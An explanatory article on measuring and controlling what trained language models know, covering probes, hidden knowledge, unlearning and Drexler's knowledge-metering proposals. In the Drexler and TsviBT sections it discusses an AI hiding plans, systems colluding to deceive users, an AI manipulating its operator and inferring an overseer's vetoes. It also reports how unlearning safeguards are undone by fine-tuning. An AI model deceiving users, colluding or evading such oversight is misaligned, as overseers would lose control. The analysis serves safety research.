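# Measuring and Controlling What Trained AI Models Know

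## What it means for a model to know something

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use those probabilities to write their answers one word at a time. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world. Current models can give the boiling point of ethanol or summarize the plot of *Middlemarch* without using a search engine. A trained model's *knowledge content* is the facts and subject knowledge it can draw on without being given them. Nobody wrote that content down in advance, so people must either run experiments after training to find out what a model knows, or control what it learns by choosing its training data.

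### From text to parameters

Most of a model's knowledge content comes from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. A model consists of layers of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or *weights*, and it reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the training text the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that really follows. The *loss* measures how far off the model was. In the standard form that Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, set out, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

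loss = −log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next stretch of text. Developers usually follow pretraining with *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

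Training does not store each fact in a separate entry. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, in which text is turned into parameters and some of the information is lost. The paper's experiments used made-up biographies, each of which gave a person's birthplace, university, employer and so on. The model first learned which birthplaces were common overall. Its loss then stopped falling for a while, at the lowest level possible for a guesser who knows the overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. (With 200 equally common birthplaces, that level would be log 200, or about 5.3.) The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to link particular people to particular places only after the plateau ended.

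That plateau is useful because a model whose loss drops below it must have stored something about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on sentences it had not seen in training, because they distinguish knowledge from memorisation. A model that can only reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a string, while one that can use the fact in other wordings has knowledge.

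Models encounter facts at irregular intervals in ordinary pretraining text and partly forget them in between. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracks new facts through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model. Each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability of the right words, but part of the gain faded before the next encounter. A model may therefore not have retained a fact that was in its training text, so developers cannot tell which facts it learned just by looking at the data.

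Developers cannot read what a model knows directly from its weights. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Developers have to ask the model instead, but a set of questions can only find what its writers thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) calls this problem availability bias. The way around it is to have a model state everything it can about one thing, then about each new name in its answer, and so on. The paper cites one such effort that collected 100 million statements about 6 million things, at a cost of more than $10,000. Even that collection only records what one model produced under one kind of prompt, including its mistakes.

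The obvious reason to want a full list of a model's knowledge is the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a frontier model as, among other things, "a large store of knowledge", some of which can be used for good or harm. Virology, for example, can help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen. An overseer deciding whether to release a model would therefore want to know how much virology it contains.

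A list would also help to predict failures. How models acquire capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly. Wrong answers also have more than one cause. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to reach, because the first problem calls for more or better pretraining and the second for changes in later training. A developer who tries to delete a subject from a model also needs some way to check whether it is gone. The engineer Eric Drexler made the broader claim in 2015 that controlling what a system knows at the start makes its behaviour easier to govern.

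### Four senses of knowing

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) observes that there is "no clear definition" of the kind of knowledge that language models might acquire, and proposes a notion from philosophy, tacit knowledge. Experimenters have mostly picked a test and counted whatever passes it as knowledge. Four such tests matter here, and they can give conflicting results for the same fact.

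The following example and its figures are invented. Suppose that an architect named Edda Marrow designed the lighthouse at Tarn Hollow. Model A's pretraining data included this fact a few times. The developers of model B removed every text about lighthouses from its data before training began, a practice known as *data filtering*.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in eight tries, without help | 1 | 0 |
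| Wrong names, out of three, that an internal score puts below the right one | 3 | 1 |
| Right answers in eight tries, with a guidebook page that names Marrow | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers in eight tries, after an attempt to erase the fact and brief retraining on other lighthouses | 7 | 0 |

In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers questions about it correctly. Models choose their answers partly at random, so one answer proves little, and researchers ask each question repeatedly. Several schemes label a fact known, weak or unknown according to how often the answers are right. Calderon and colleagues take eight answers to each question and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. The model must meet this threshold on four questions per fact, two in each direction, because a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig may fail when asked which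 band played its first gig at that club. By this standard, Model A does not know who designed the lighthouse, because only one of its eight answers was right.

Yet the one right answer might be more than luck. Between reading a question and producing an answer, a model computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, its *internal states*, and these can carry information that never reaches the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that covers both places. Collect the right answer and some plausible wrong ones, give each a score, and compute

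K = (pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal states. Suppose model A's probability of producing each name is 0.48 for Robert Stevenson (a real, famous lighthouse engineer), 0.22 for Thomas Lorne, 0.11 for Edda Marrow and 0.06 for James Pell. Marrow, the correct answer, scores higher than only one of the three wrong names, so K is 1/3. A score computed from the internal states might be 0.62 for Marrow, 0.31 for Stevenson, 0.12 for Lorne and 0.05 for Pell, which makes K equal to 1. The difference between the two K values is *hidden knowledge*, which shows in the internal states but not in the answers.

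An internal score usually comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the model's internal states, in this case whether an answer is correct. Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots its hits against its false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. K is a similar measure, but it is calculated separately for each question.

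Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on one set of facts and tested it on about 1,700 questions about others, so that it could not have learned the answers in training. In three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, the internal score was higher than every external one, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, while the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

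Outsiders can't inspect the internal states of commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues test for stored facts by behaviour. They show the model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact and check whether it continues correctly. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, yet they failed on 26–34% when they had to answer questions without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. A better prompt may therefore be enough to recover much of what looks like hidden knowledge. However, the facts all came from Wikipedia, which is about as favourable a source as possible, so the percentages may not carry over to obscure technical material.

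Models A and B score the same when they are given the guidebook page. *Knowledge in the weights* is what a model stores in its parameters, and *knowledge in context* is what a user, a document or a search tool gives it while it works. A model's skill with one does not reliably predict its skill with the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions for which it could search. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory but 36.2% when its answers had to keep to a supplied document. The tests use different questions, so the scores compare abilities, but not on the same facts.

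*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, then asked its models the same 1,000 questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models lacked the subject in their weights but still did well when given the abstract. *KScope* (2025) separates these two sources of knowledge by giving a model one status for its weights and another for its context on each question. It also distinguishes absent knowledge, where the model's answers spread over every option, from consistently wrong knowledge, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

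The last row of the table concerns removal. In removal experiments, the *forget domain* is the subject the experimenter wants the model not to know, and the *retain domain* is the set of subjects on which it should perform as well as before. Suppose that developers fine-tune model A until it never names Marrow. The fact may be gone, or it may only be harder to retrieve. One way to find out is to measure the *relearning cost*, which is the amount of further training the model needs to regain the subject. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this idea. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they found that models take much longer to learn unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning than to fit facts they already have.

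Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that the number of training steps a model needs to relearn deleted facts has no reliable baseline, and that retraining on those facts may simply teach them again. They instead retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Retraining model B on other lighthouses doesn't teach it Marrow's name, so when model A recovers her name in seven answers out of eight, the name must already have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. For facts from pretraining, at least 88% of the original accuracy came back, whichever removal method they had used.

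They also say what a real removal would look like. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the weights after a complete removal should look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. (Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.)

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can re-emerge even after fine-tuning on unrelated material, which moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a safeguard that they had added after pretraining. Their filtered models behaved much more like model B, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject itself. Earlier safeguards had failed within several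 hundred steps or fewer.

### Facts, skills and refusals

The name of the person who designed the Tarn Hollow lighthouse is a *fact*. Lighthouses are a *subject*, a body of related facts that no tester can cover completely, so any judgment about a subject rests on a sample. Designing a tower that survives a gale is a *skill*, and somebody could know every fact in the guidebook without having that skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that their multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge related to biological threats, and that a real capability to cause harm may need other things, such as the ability to use tools. Evidence that a model lacks the facts is therefore weaker evidence about what it could help someone do.

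A *disposition* is how a model tends to act, such as whether it agrees with a mistaken user or turns down a request, and it can hide what the model knows. Anthropic's researchers traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as "Michael Jordan", activates an internal "known answer" feature that switches this default off. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the default stays on and the model says that it lacks the information. When the researchers activated the feature artificially, the model said that Batkin plays chess. The feature can also activate wrongly without intervention when a model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, so a model can answer confidently without knowing the answer.

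A model can also know an answer and fail to give it, which is harder to detect. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would score. A tester who saw only the answers would conclude that the model did not know the material. But in about 93% of the cases, the feature that marks a correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The experiment is small and its write-up informal, but the base model, after pretraining alone, scored 100% even with the harmful statements included. The model therefore already had the knowledge, and later training brought out a tendency to withhold it.

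## The argument for controlling what a system knows at the start

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, planned for a more extreme situation than the release of a chatbot, in which AI systems become able to build better AI systems, which build still better ones, before anyone knows how to control the result. He assumed that nobody could read the content or mechanisms of these systems, and that people would use them anyway because the rewards were so large. He wanted to find low-risk uses that would give people more time to solve the problem of control, and might even help them solve it.

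Drexler describes a sequence in which an unguided system becomes dangerous. It improves itself, picks up broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals, makes plans on a global scale and finds effective ways to carry them out. He proposes interrupting this sequence where the system picks up knowledge. A specific plan for changing the outside world has to contain many facts about it, so a system without those facts can't make the plan, however intelligent it is.

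Drexler argues that developers could build a highly intelligent system that knows almost nothing. His example is an infant, who can learn any human language but doesn't yet know a word of one. Some infants grow up to be professors, so the ability to learn doesn't depend on already having a stock of facts.

### Distilling an empty learner

In Drexler's scheme, the opaque AI itself builds the infant. He writes AI development as an operation in which one system rewrites another so that it scores better on some metric:

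Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

If the metric rewards performance, the new AI is smarter than the old one. But developers can choose a different metric. Drexler has the initial AI work on a copy of itself and look for the smallest system that still passes a set of tests:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest size that passes the tests) → distilled AI

The "MDL" in his title stands for *minimum description length*. A system's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it completely. The tests measure learning by having each candidate study a curriculum and then perform. Storing a fact that the curriculum will teach makes a candidate bigger without improving its performance, so the smallest successful system leaves the fact out.

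The knowledge to remove is *contingent knowledge*, facts that could have been otherwise and that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. His main example is vocabulary. He also includes most of biology and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge the learner has to keep probably belongs to mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. Removing contingent facts also removes plans for the outside world, because those plans consist of such facts.

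Engineers now usually use "distillation" to mean training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". That kind of distillation passes content on to the student, whereas Drexler's was meant to leave as much content as possible behind.

### Why a small learner cannot hold a dictionary

Drexler says that vocabulary is bulky and impossible to guess, since a guesser can't tell whether the words should be English or Klingon. He doesn't give figures, so the ones below are invented to show how the argument works.

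Suppose that the complete description of a learner takes 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes. Suppose also that a language has 50,000 words, and that each word takes 40 bits to specify, including its spelling and some link to its meaning. The vocabulary then needs

50,000 × 40 = 2,000,000 bits

which is two and a half times the size of the whole learner. At most 20,000 words would fit, and they would leave no room for the ability to learn. If that ability takes up 700,000 bits, the remaining 100,000 can hold 2,500 words.

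A clever encoding can't get around this. There are 2^2,000,000 equally possible vocabularies, but fewer than 2^800,001 descriptions of up to 800,000 bits. Any fixed way of decoding descriptions into vocabularies can therefore produce fewer than one in 2^1,199,999 of the vocabularies, or about one in 10^361,000. This result depends only on the length of the learner's code, so an overseer can rely on it without understanding the code.

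However, the result holds only if each word still takes 40 bits after the best possible compression. Real words share roots and follow spelling patterns, and if a good scheme reduced them to 15 bits each, the vocabulary would take 750,000 bits and fit. The description must also be complete. Drexler suggests that it could refer to ready-made algorithms in a library, so that each algorithm adds only the few bits of its index number. If that library contained a dictionary, a single index number could give the learner all 50,000 words, so an overseer would have to check the library as well.

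More seriously, the count limits how much a learner holds, but not what it holds. At eight bits a character and 3,000 characters a page, the spare 100,000 bits could hold four pages of plain text, which is plenty for a short set of harmful instructions. Drexler relies on the pressure to be small to keep such instructions out. Bits that don't help with the tests count against the learner, so the distilling AI should remove them. This assurance is weaker than the count because it depends on whether the distilling AI tries to remove those bits and how well it does so.

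An untrustworthy AI might hide its plans in parts that the learner needs to pass the tests. Drexler replies that a capable distiller could replace those parts with compact ones that do the same work, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it. He would rather avoid the situation. Developers normally save copies of a system as they build it, so they could return to a copy from before the trouble started and redo the later steps differently. This works if the ability to improve AI appears before dangerous goals do, or if developers can make it appear first. Drexler states this assumption openly, and much of the scheme depends on it. If the first AI that can distil a learner already has goals to protect, developers would be relying on an adversary to distil it.

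Modern distillation offers some recent evidence on whether an ability can pass from one system to another without the first system's unwanted traits. A student can pick up a teacher's preferences along with its skills. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) presents a method that kept the ability gains of ordinary distillation while greatly reducing the transfer of a preference for a particular animal, which stood in for a worse trait. This is encouraging for Drexler's general idea, but the method didn't eliminate the transfer, and it was tested on a liking for an animal rather than a hidden plan.

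The counting argument is of little use for today's large models. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, which is 64,000 times what the invented vocabulary needs. In practice, the parameters hold far fewer bits of factual knowledge, but still enough for many such vocabularies. For these models, an overseer has to look at what they were trained on.

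### Metering, restarting and specialising

*Knowledge metering* is Drexler's term for controlling and recording the information that a learning system receives. Once developers have their nearly empty learner, they copy it and teach each copy a narrow subject. One might learn to prove theorems, another to design computer chips. A third might learn to solve the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of a hypersonic aircraft without learning a human language or anything about politics. Developers can then distil each specialist again to remove whatever its subject doesn't require, even its ability to learn.

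The audit follows from this procedure. Everything a specialist knows has to come from one of four places:

- the small remainder left in the distilled learner
- the curriculum
- the tasks that people later give it
- whatever it can work out from the other three

The size of the learner limits the first, and developers have a complete record of the second. An overseer can therefore learn a good deal about what the specialist doesn't know by reading the syllabus. This requires no probes or question banks, and it works however the specialist encodes its knowledge. Models forget part of what they read, as the experiments with OLMo-7B showed, so the record gives only an upper limit on what the specialist knows, but that is enough for someone who wants to be sure that a subject is absent.

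The tasks are harder to control, because people have to describe a problem to get it solved, and the description may reveal a lot. Drexler proposes starting every task from the same saved state, so that a specialist that reads a detailed specification for one task retains none of it for the next. This is also good engineering, since a system that never changes behaves consistently and is easier to debug. Developers who want some learning from task to task could keep only certain products, such as theorems, circuits or mechanical designs, in a compact standard form.

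Narrow specialists can't do much alone, so Drexler combines them. The appendix to his report sketches a system for engineering design. Suppose a user wants a lighter pump housing. A "chat-and-sketch bot" knows the user's language and enough engineering to discuss the request, and turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of requirements. The next specialist converts these into a formal physical description, with loads, temperatures and dimensions. Only that description reaches the specialists that generate designs and score them in simulation. They don't need to know that there is a user, or what people use pumps for. A curator files the best designs in a catalogue, where the generators can look them up later, so the system gets better at designing housings while its parts stay the same.

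Drexler believed that his scheme fitted the normal practice of 2015. A machine learning system at that time was a short program that turned gigabytes of training data into megabytes of opaque numbers, so the ability to learn (the program) was already separate from the knowledge (the numbers). The separation is less clear in large language models. The program that trains one is still short, but much of the model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt appears only after it has been trained on an enormous amount of text, which also gives it knowledge. Drexler allowed for this possibility, and meant distillation to separate the ability from the knowledge if they became entangled. It is an open question whether a compact learner could keep that ability without the knowledge.

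### What Drexler changed in 2019

Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) placed the scheme within a broader account of advanced AI. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task, and sees no need for a single agent that does everything. Distillation becomes a fallback in case development produces opaque, untrusted systems anyway.

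He also describes it more exactly. The distilled learner is now a "learning kernel", and developers look for the kernel with the lowest value of

a × (bits in the kernel) + b × (computing resources used to expand it)

where a is large compared with b. The bits are those of a string that decompresses and compiles into the working system. A kernel counts as general if the systems that grow out of it can perform a wide range of demonstration tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis, strategic planning and theorem proving.

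In this version, several different AI systems compete to produce the smallest kernel. This better addresses the worry about hidden plans, since a kernel containing a plan would lose to a smaller one without it. But this works only if at least one system leaves the plan out and the plan is long enough to affect the score noticeably.

Drexler also states the general principle behind metering more clearly in the 2019 report: information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its state and outputs. No system could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that includes no language. Likewise, one component can't pass information it lacks to another, whatever private code they use to exchange messages.

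Drexler departed from his earlier emphasis by accepting that some tasks, such as translation, need broad knowledge of the human world. A good translator has to know about people's motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. Google had recently trained a single network of 278 million parameters to translate between 12 pairs of languages, and Drexler expected such systems to take in more and more knowledge of the world. He didn't find this dangerous, because a system trained to translate turns one string of text into another and does nothing else. Developers can therefore limit what a system does by restricting what it knows or by training it on a narrow task.

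The example is partly outdated because chatbots also turn one string of text into another, so the form of the task doesn't limit a system much. Narrow training might limit it more, but developers train today's leading language models on text of every kind and then on a wide variety of tasks. Neither of Drexler's limits applies to such models unless someone deliberately imposes it.

Drexler has kept to the main idea since. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that machine learning can be "collective, auditable, filtered, and factored", and that a trained model can stay frozen wherever that is useful. He also predicts that knowledge will move out of opaque parameters and into explicit stores that people can update. If that happens, auditors could read the stores, but they would still have to find out what remained in the parameters.

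### Education instead of ignorance

A system that starts out ignorant won't necessarily stay that way. *Safe Baby AGI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, appeared in the same year as Drexler's first report and started from much the same premise, but came to a different conclusion. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can cope with environments its designers didn't foresee. They agree that it will begin with little knowledge and few resources, like a baby, and will be fairly harmless at that stage. But it has to adapt to whatever it meets, so its response to a new situation will come to depend mostly on how experience has shaped its original motives and knowledge. They conclude that even somebody with the complete blueprint and source code couldn't predict its behaviour far ahead, so no mathematical proof can guarantee that it is safe.

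Their remedy is for developers to teach the young system peaceful and effective ways to reach its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. Developers should also watch it closely. A young system can't yet hide its abilities or persuade its keepers to let it out, so they would notice if it began to learn about warfare or collect resources, and could step in. Bieger and colleagues single out two events, learning to read and getting access to the internet, because a system would gain vast amounts of knowledge once both had happened.

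Bieger and colleagues agree with Drexler more than their different remedies suggest. They argue that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have and has never practised, which is close to the reasoning behind metering. Their claim that nobody can prove a learning system safe is also compatible with Drexler's count of bits, which is a guarantee about content and not about good behaviour.

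The underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether a useful system must keep learning while it works. Bieger and colleagues say it must, or it isn't general. Drexler thinks people assume this only because learning and doing go together in humans. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can't form long-term memories because of a drug. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call them intelligent. Separating learning from doing is routine in software, because each released version of a system can be fixed.

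Current practice mostly matches what Drexler proposed. Developers train a language model and then release it with its weights fixed, so a conversation with one user doesn't change the weights used for the next. But a model with fixed weights can still use knowledge supplied in its context, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did. If it has a search engine, or notes it saved from earlier tasks, it is learning in the sense that worried Bieger and colleagues. Drexler's principle covers this case because it applies to inputs during use as well as training, but overseers would have to control every document and search result as strictly as the training curriculum.

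Language models also never quite had the gentle infancy that Bieger and colleagues describe. A model does start out ignorant, with random parameters, but by the time anyone has a conversation with it, it has read more text than a person could in many lifetimes. It learns to read and takes in a large part of the internet during the same process, pretraining, and no teacher steps in along the way. Anyone who wants to raise such a model well therefore has to begin by choosing its pretraining text, and a follower of Drexler would begin there too. Several groups have now run experiments to test whether that choice changes how a model later behaves.

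### What a system can work out for itself

The last of the four sources of knowledge, inference, is the hardest to limit. Drexler acknowledges that the limits of inference will sometimes be clear, but that for informal knowledge of the world, how much a system could infer may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

His hypersonic aircraft shows both cases. He would like the specialist that designs it to know nothing of geophysics. But the specialist needs the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and to plan a long flight it needs the radius of the planet, about 6,371 kilometres. If its physics course included the gravitational constant, it can now calculate the mass of the Earth:

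M = g × R² / G = 9.81 × (6.371 × 10^6)² / (6.674 × 10^−11) ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 kilograms

The system can calculate that from these three numbers without being taught it, but it cannot calculate the name of a capital city from them. In general, a system can easily work out facts missing from its curriculum if they follow from general laws, but hardly ever if they depend on history.

Information theory makes the second half of this exact. Let F be a forbidden fact, D everything that a system has received, and R any result that it computes from D. Then

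I(F; R) ≤ I(F; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking can't add information about F that the inputs didn't contain. If D reveals nothing about F, the system will never know F, even if it is superintelligent. The difficulty is that real training text usually reveals something about nearly everything. Books on farming, sewage and vaccines all contain hints about infectious disease, and nobody knows how to calculate how much they give away together.

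The inequality also treats every consequence of the data as information the system already has, including consequences that would take a billion years to compute. A more practical limit would count only what the system has had time to work out. In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, TsviBT (2016) tried to define such a limit by measuring how much a good predictor with limited computing power changes its forecast of one computation when given the result of another.

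Suppose X and Y are two long, unrelated computations that each give 0 or 1, and Z is 1 if their results differ and 0 if they agree. In the ordinary sense, Y alone gives no information about Z. But a predictor that learns Y can devote all its effort to X, so its confidence in the right value of Z might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. TsviBT calls this gain *logical information*.

With such a measure, an overseer could control what an AI computes as well as what data it gets. For example, the overseer might want to keep the AI from learning about its human operator, because an AI that can predict the operator could also manipulate the operator. Before the AI runs a computation, the overseer would check whether the result would make the operator much easier to predict, and veto it if so. The AI could think about anything else without restriction. TsviBT concluded that this approach doesn't work.

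Some of the reasons are technical. The overseer has to read everything the AI has already computed, which takes longer as the AI computes more. But given enough time, the overseer's predictor can work out the operator's responses by itself. After that, the predictor learns nothing new about the operator from any computation, so the overseer approves them all. The AI can also infer from each veto that the blocked computation had to do with the operator.

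A deeper problem is that doing useful work for people reveals information about them. Suppose somebody asks the AI for a cancer treatment. A good answer is one that doctors and patients would accept, so finding it partly involves learning what people accept. An overseer that blocks all such information also blocks the treatment. If it lets some through, it has to decide how much is safe, and manipulation may not require much. For example, a simple program with plenty of data on which headlines people click can find effective ones without anything like a model of a human mind.

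Drexler's engineering system contains a partial answer. The specialists that design the pump housing receive loads and dimensions, and no information about what the user believes or wants except what the specification implies. A specification can reveal something about people, as the height of a chair indicates the length of a human leg, but this is little help to a manipulator. The arrangement works because engineers can write down what they need in physical terms. That would be much harder in medicine, law or teaching, where the problems involve people. The case for metering is therefore strongest for mathematics and engineering, and much weaker for the subjects that many people would like AI to help with.

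The objection that a system can infer what it wasn't taught applies more strongly to filtering pretraining data than to Drexler's proposal. Drexler's developers choose what the system may learn and leave out everything else, whereas filtering removes only the forbidden subject. Developers who filter have to define that subject and find all the text that bears on it, and their model keeps a wide general education from which to infer what is missing. Filtering experiments, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, therefore test an easier and weaker measure than Drexler's. If a filtered model can't recover a subject despite its other knowledge, that supports his stricter scheme. The scheme might still work even if the filtered model can recover the subject.

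In a footnote to the 2019 report, Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce a great deal about the world from almost nothing, guess that others like them exist, and silently agree to deceive their users. He replies that systems this clever would also deduce that they were surrounded by systems unlike themselves, including critics and competitors with different knowledge, and that a conspiracy would probably fail. He may be right, but in this reply he accepts that metering has failed to keep the systems ignorant and relies instead on how people arrange them.

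### Putting the specialists back together

Drexler uses examples such as companies and armies, which consist of specialists but can do far more than any of their members, to show that narrow systems can be useful in combination. He sees that these examples also show a weakness in that arrangement. "In themselves, these techniques cannot ensure safety", he writes, because somebody could combine safe specialists into a system with practically unlimited powers.

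Combining specialists also undermines the audit. Suppose one specialist knows the strength of gravity and the radius of the Earth, and another knows the gravitational constant. Neither can calculate the mass of the Earth alone, but they can calculate it together if they can exchange messages. An overseer who read the two syllabuses separately would not have found the Earth's mass in either. With a hundred specialists, the overseer has to consider what follows from all hundred syllabuses together, and that combined curriculum may not be narrow.

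Drexler would have each specialist accept tasks and return results only in the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications, and go back to its saved state after each task. In 2019 he added advice on arranging larger groups. Because collusion is easier among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, he advised developers to use many different systems, have some of them criticise the rest, and withhold from each any information it doesn't need.

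These measures should make it difficult for a group of specialists to become dangerous by accident. They do little against people who want a general agent and are willing to connect the parts more freely. Such people would not have to cross a clear line. Designing a circuit and planning a campaign both consist of finding means to an end, and Drexler concedes that they lie on a continuum. A system built exactly to his template could still pose unacceptable risks. FHI, the Oxford institute that published the 2015 report, described the range of safe applications as an open question when it announced the report.

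## Asking a model a large bank of questions

Today's large models are trained on far too much text for anyone to find out what they might know by reading it all, as Drexler's overseers could with a system's syllabus, so researchers question the models instead. The method began with fill-in-the-blank tests. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gave models sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and counted how often the right word ranked first. The best model, BERT-large, ranked it first for about a third of the facts taken from Wikidata, a public database. Newer models can answer ordinary questions, and testers can ask them a great many.

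*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) asked five models about 791,060 facts in both Arabic and English, and collected eight answers to each question, or about 12.7 million answers per model. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

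### Building and grading the facts

Aijaz and colleagues wanted facts that are public and easy to check but rare in training text, so they used facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. For each fact, GLM-5.2, a model they excluded from the test, wrote an Arabic question and a separate English question and supplied the answer and the Wikipedia sentence that supports it. Another model then checked each fact against its sentence. The researchers also recorded how often people view each article, to compare famous subjects with obscure ones.

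Because there were so many answers, a program graded them. It marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring differences such as Arabic vowel marks. An answer that hedged, for instance with "I don't know", never counted as correct. The program could reject a correct answer, because an Arabic name can have several English spellings and a model may use one that isn't among the reference answers. In a pilot with 200 English questions, adding alternative names and spellings raised the number of facts counted as known from 6 to 30 for the same model.

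### From eight answers to a label

A fact counts as *known* if at least 75% of the answers are right, *weak* if at least 25% are, and *unknown* otherwise. With eight usable answers, known means six or more right, weak means two to five, and unknown means one or none.

Suppose that a model gives the right answer to some question exactly half the time. Eight answers can then come out in 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns of right and wrong:

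| Label | Right answers | Patterns | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 6, 7 or 8 | 28 + 8 + 1 = 37 | 14% |
| Weak | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 28 + 56 + 70 + 56 = 210 | 82% |
| Unknown | 0 or 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 4% |

So a fact's label depends partly on luck, especially near a cut-off. A fact that the model gets right one time in four is labelled weak in 63% of runs and unknown in nearly all the rest. When Aijaz and colleagues asked Gemma-4-12B about 5,004 of the facts a second time, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak labels did.

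Aijaz and colleagues adapted this scheme from Gekhman and colleagues, whose study of fine-tuning used a stricter definition of unknown. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random ones, and they called a fact unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. Model A named Edda Marrow, the invented lighthouse architect, once in eight tries, which makes her unknown by Aijaz and colleagues' rule. In 170 answers the model would almost certainly name her at least once, and she would count as weakly known. The two studies' percentages of "unknown" facts therefore can't be compared directly.

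### What the five models did not know

Most facts in the bank were unknown to each model, from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-viewed articles, at least 58% were unknown to each model.

Calderon and colleagues got a far more favourable result for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but they used different facts, and completing a cut-off passage is easier than answering a bare question. Together, the two results mostly show how much a measure of what models know depends on the choice of facts, models and test.

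Gemma-4-31B has 2.6 times as many parameters as Gemma-4-12B and knew more of the facts, 12.9% against 6.5% in Arabic and 17.0% against 10.0% in English. But at least 80% of the bank was still unknown to it in both languages. Of the facts unknown to the larger model, 98% were also unknown to the smaller one.

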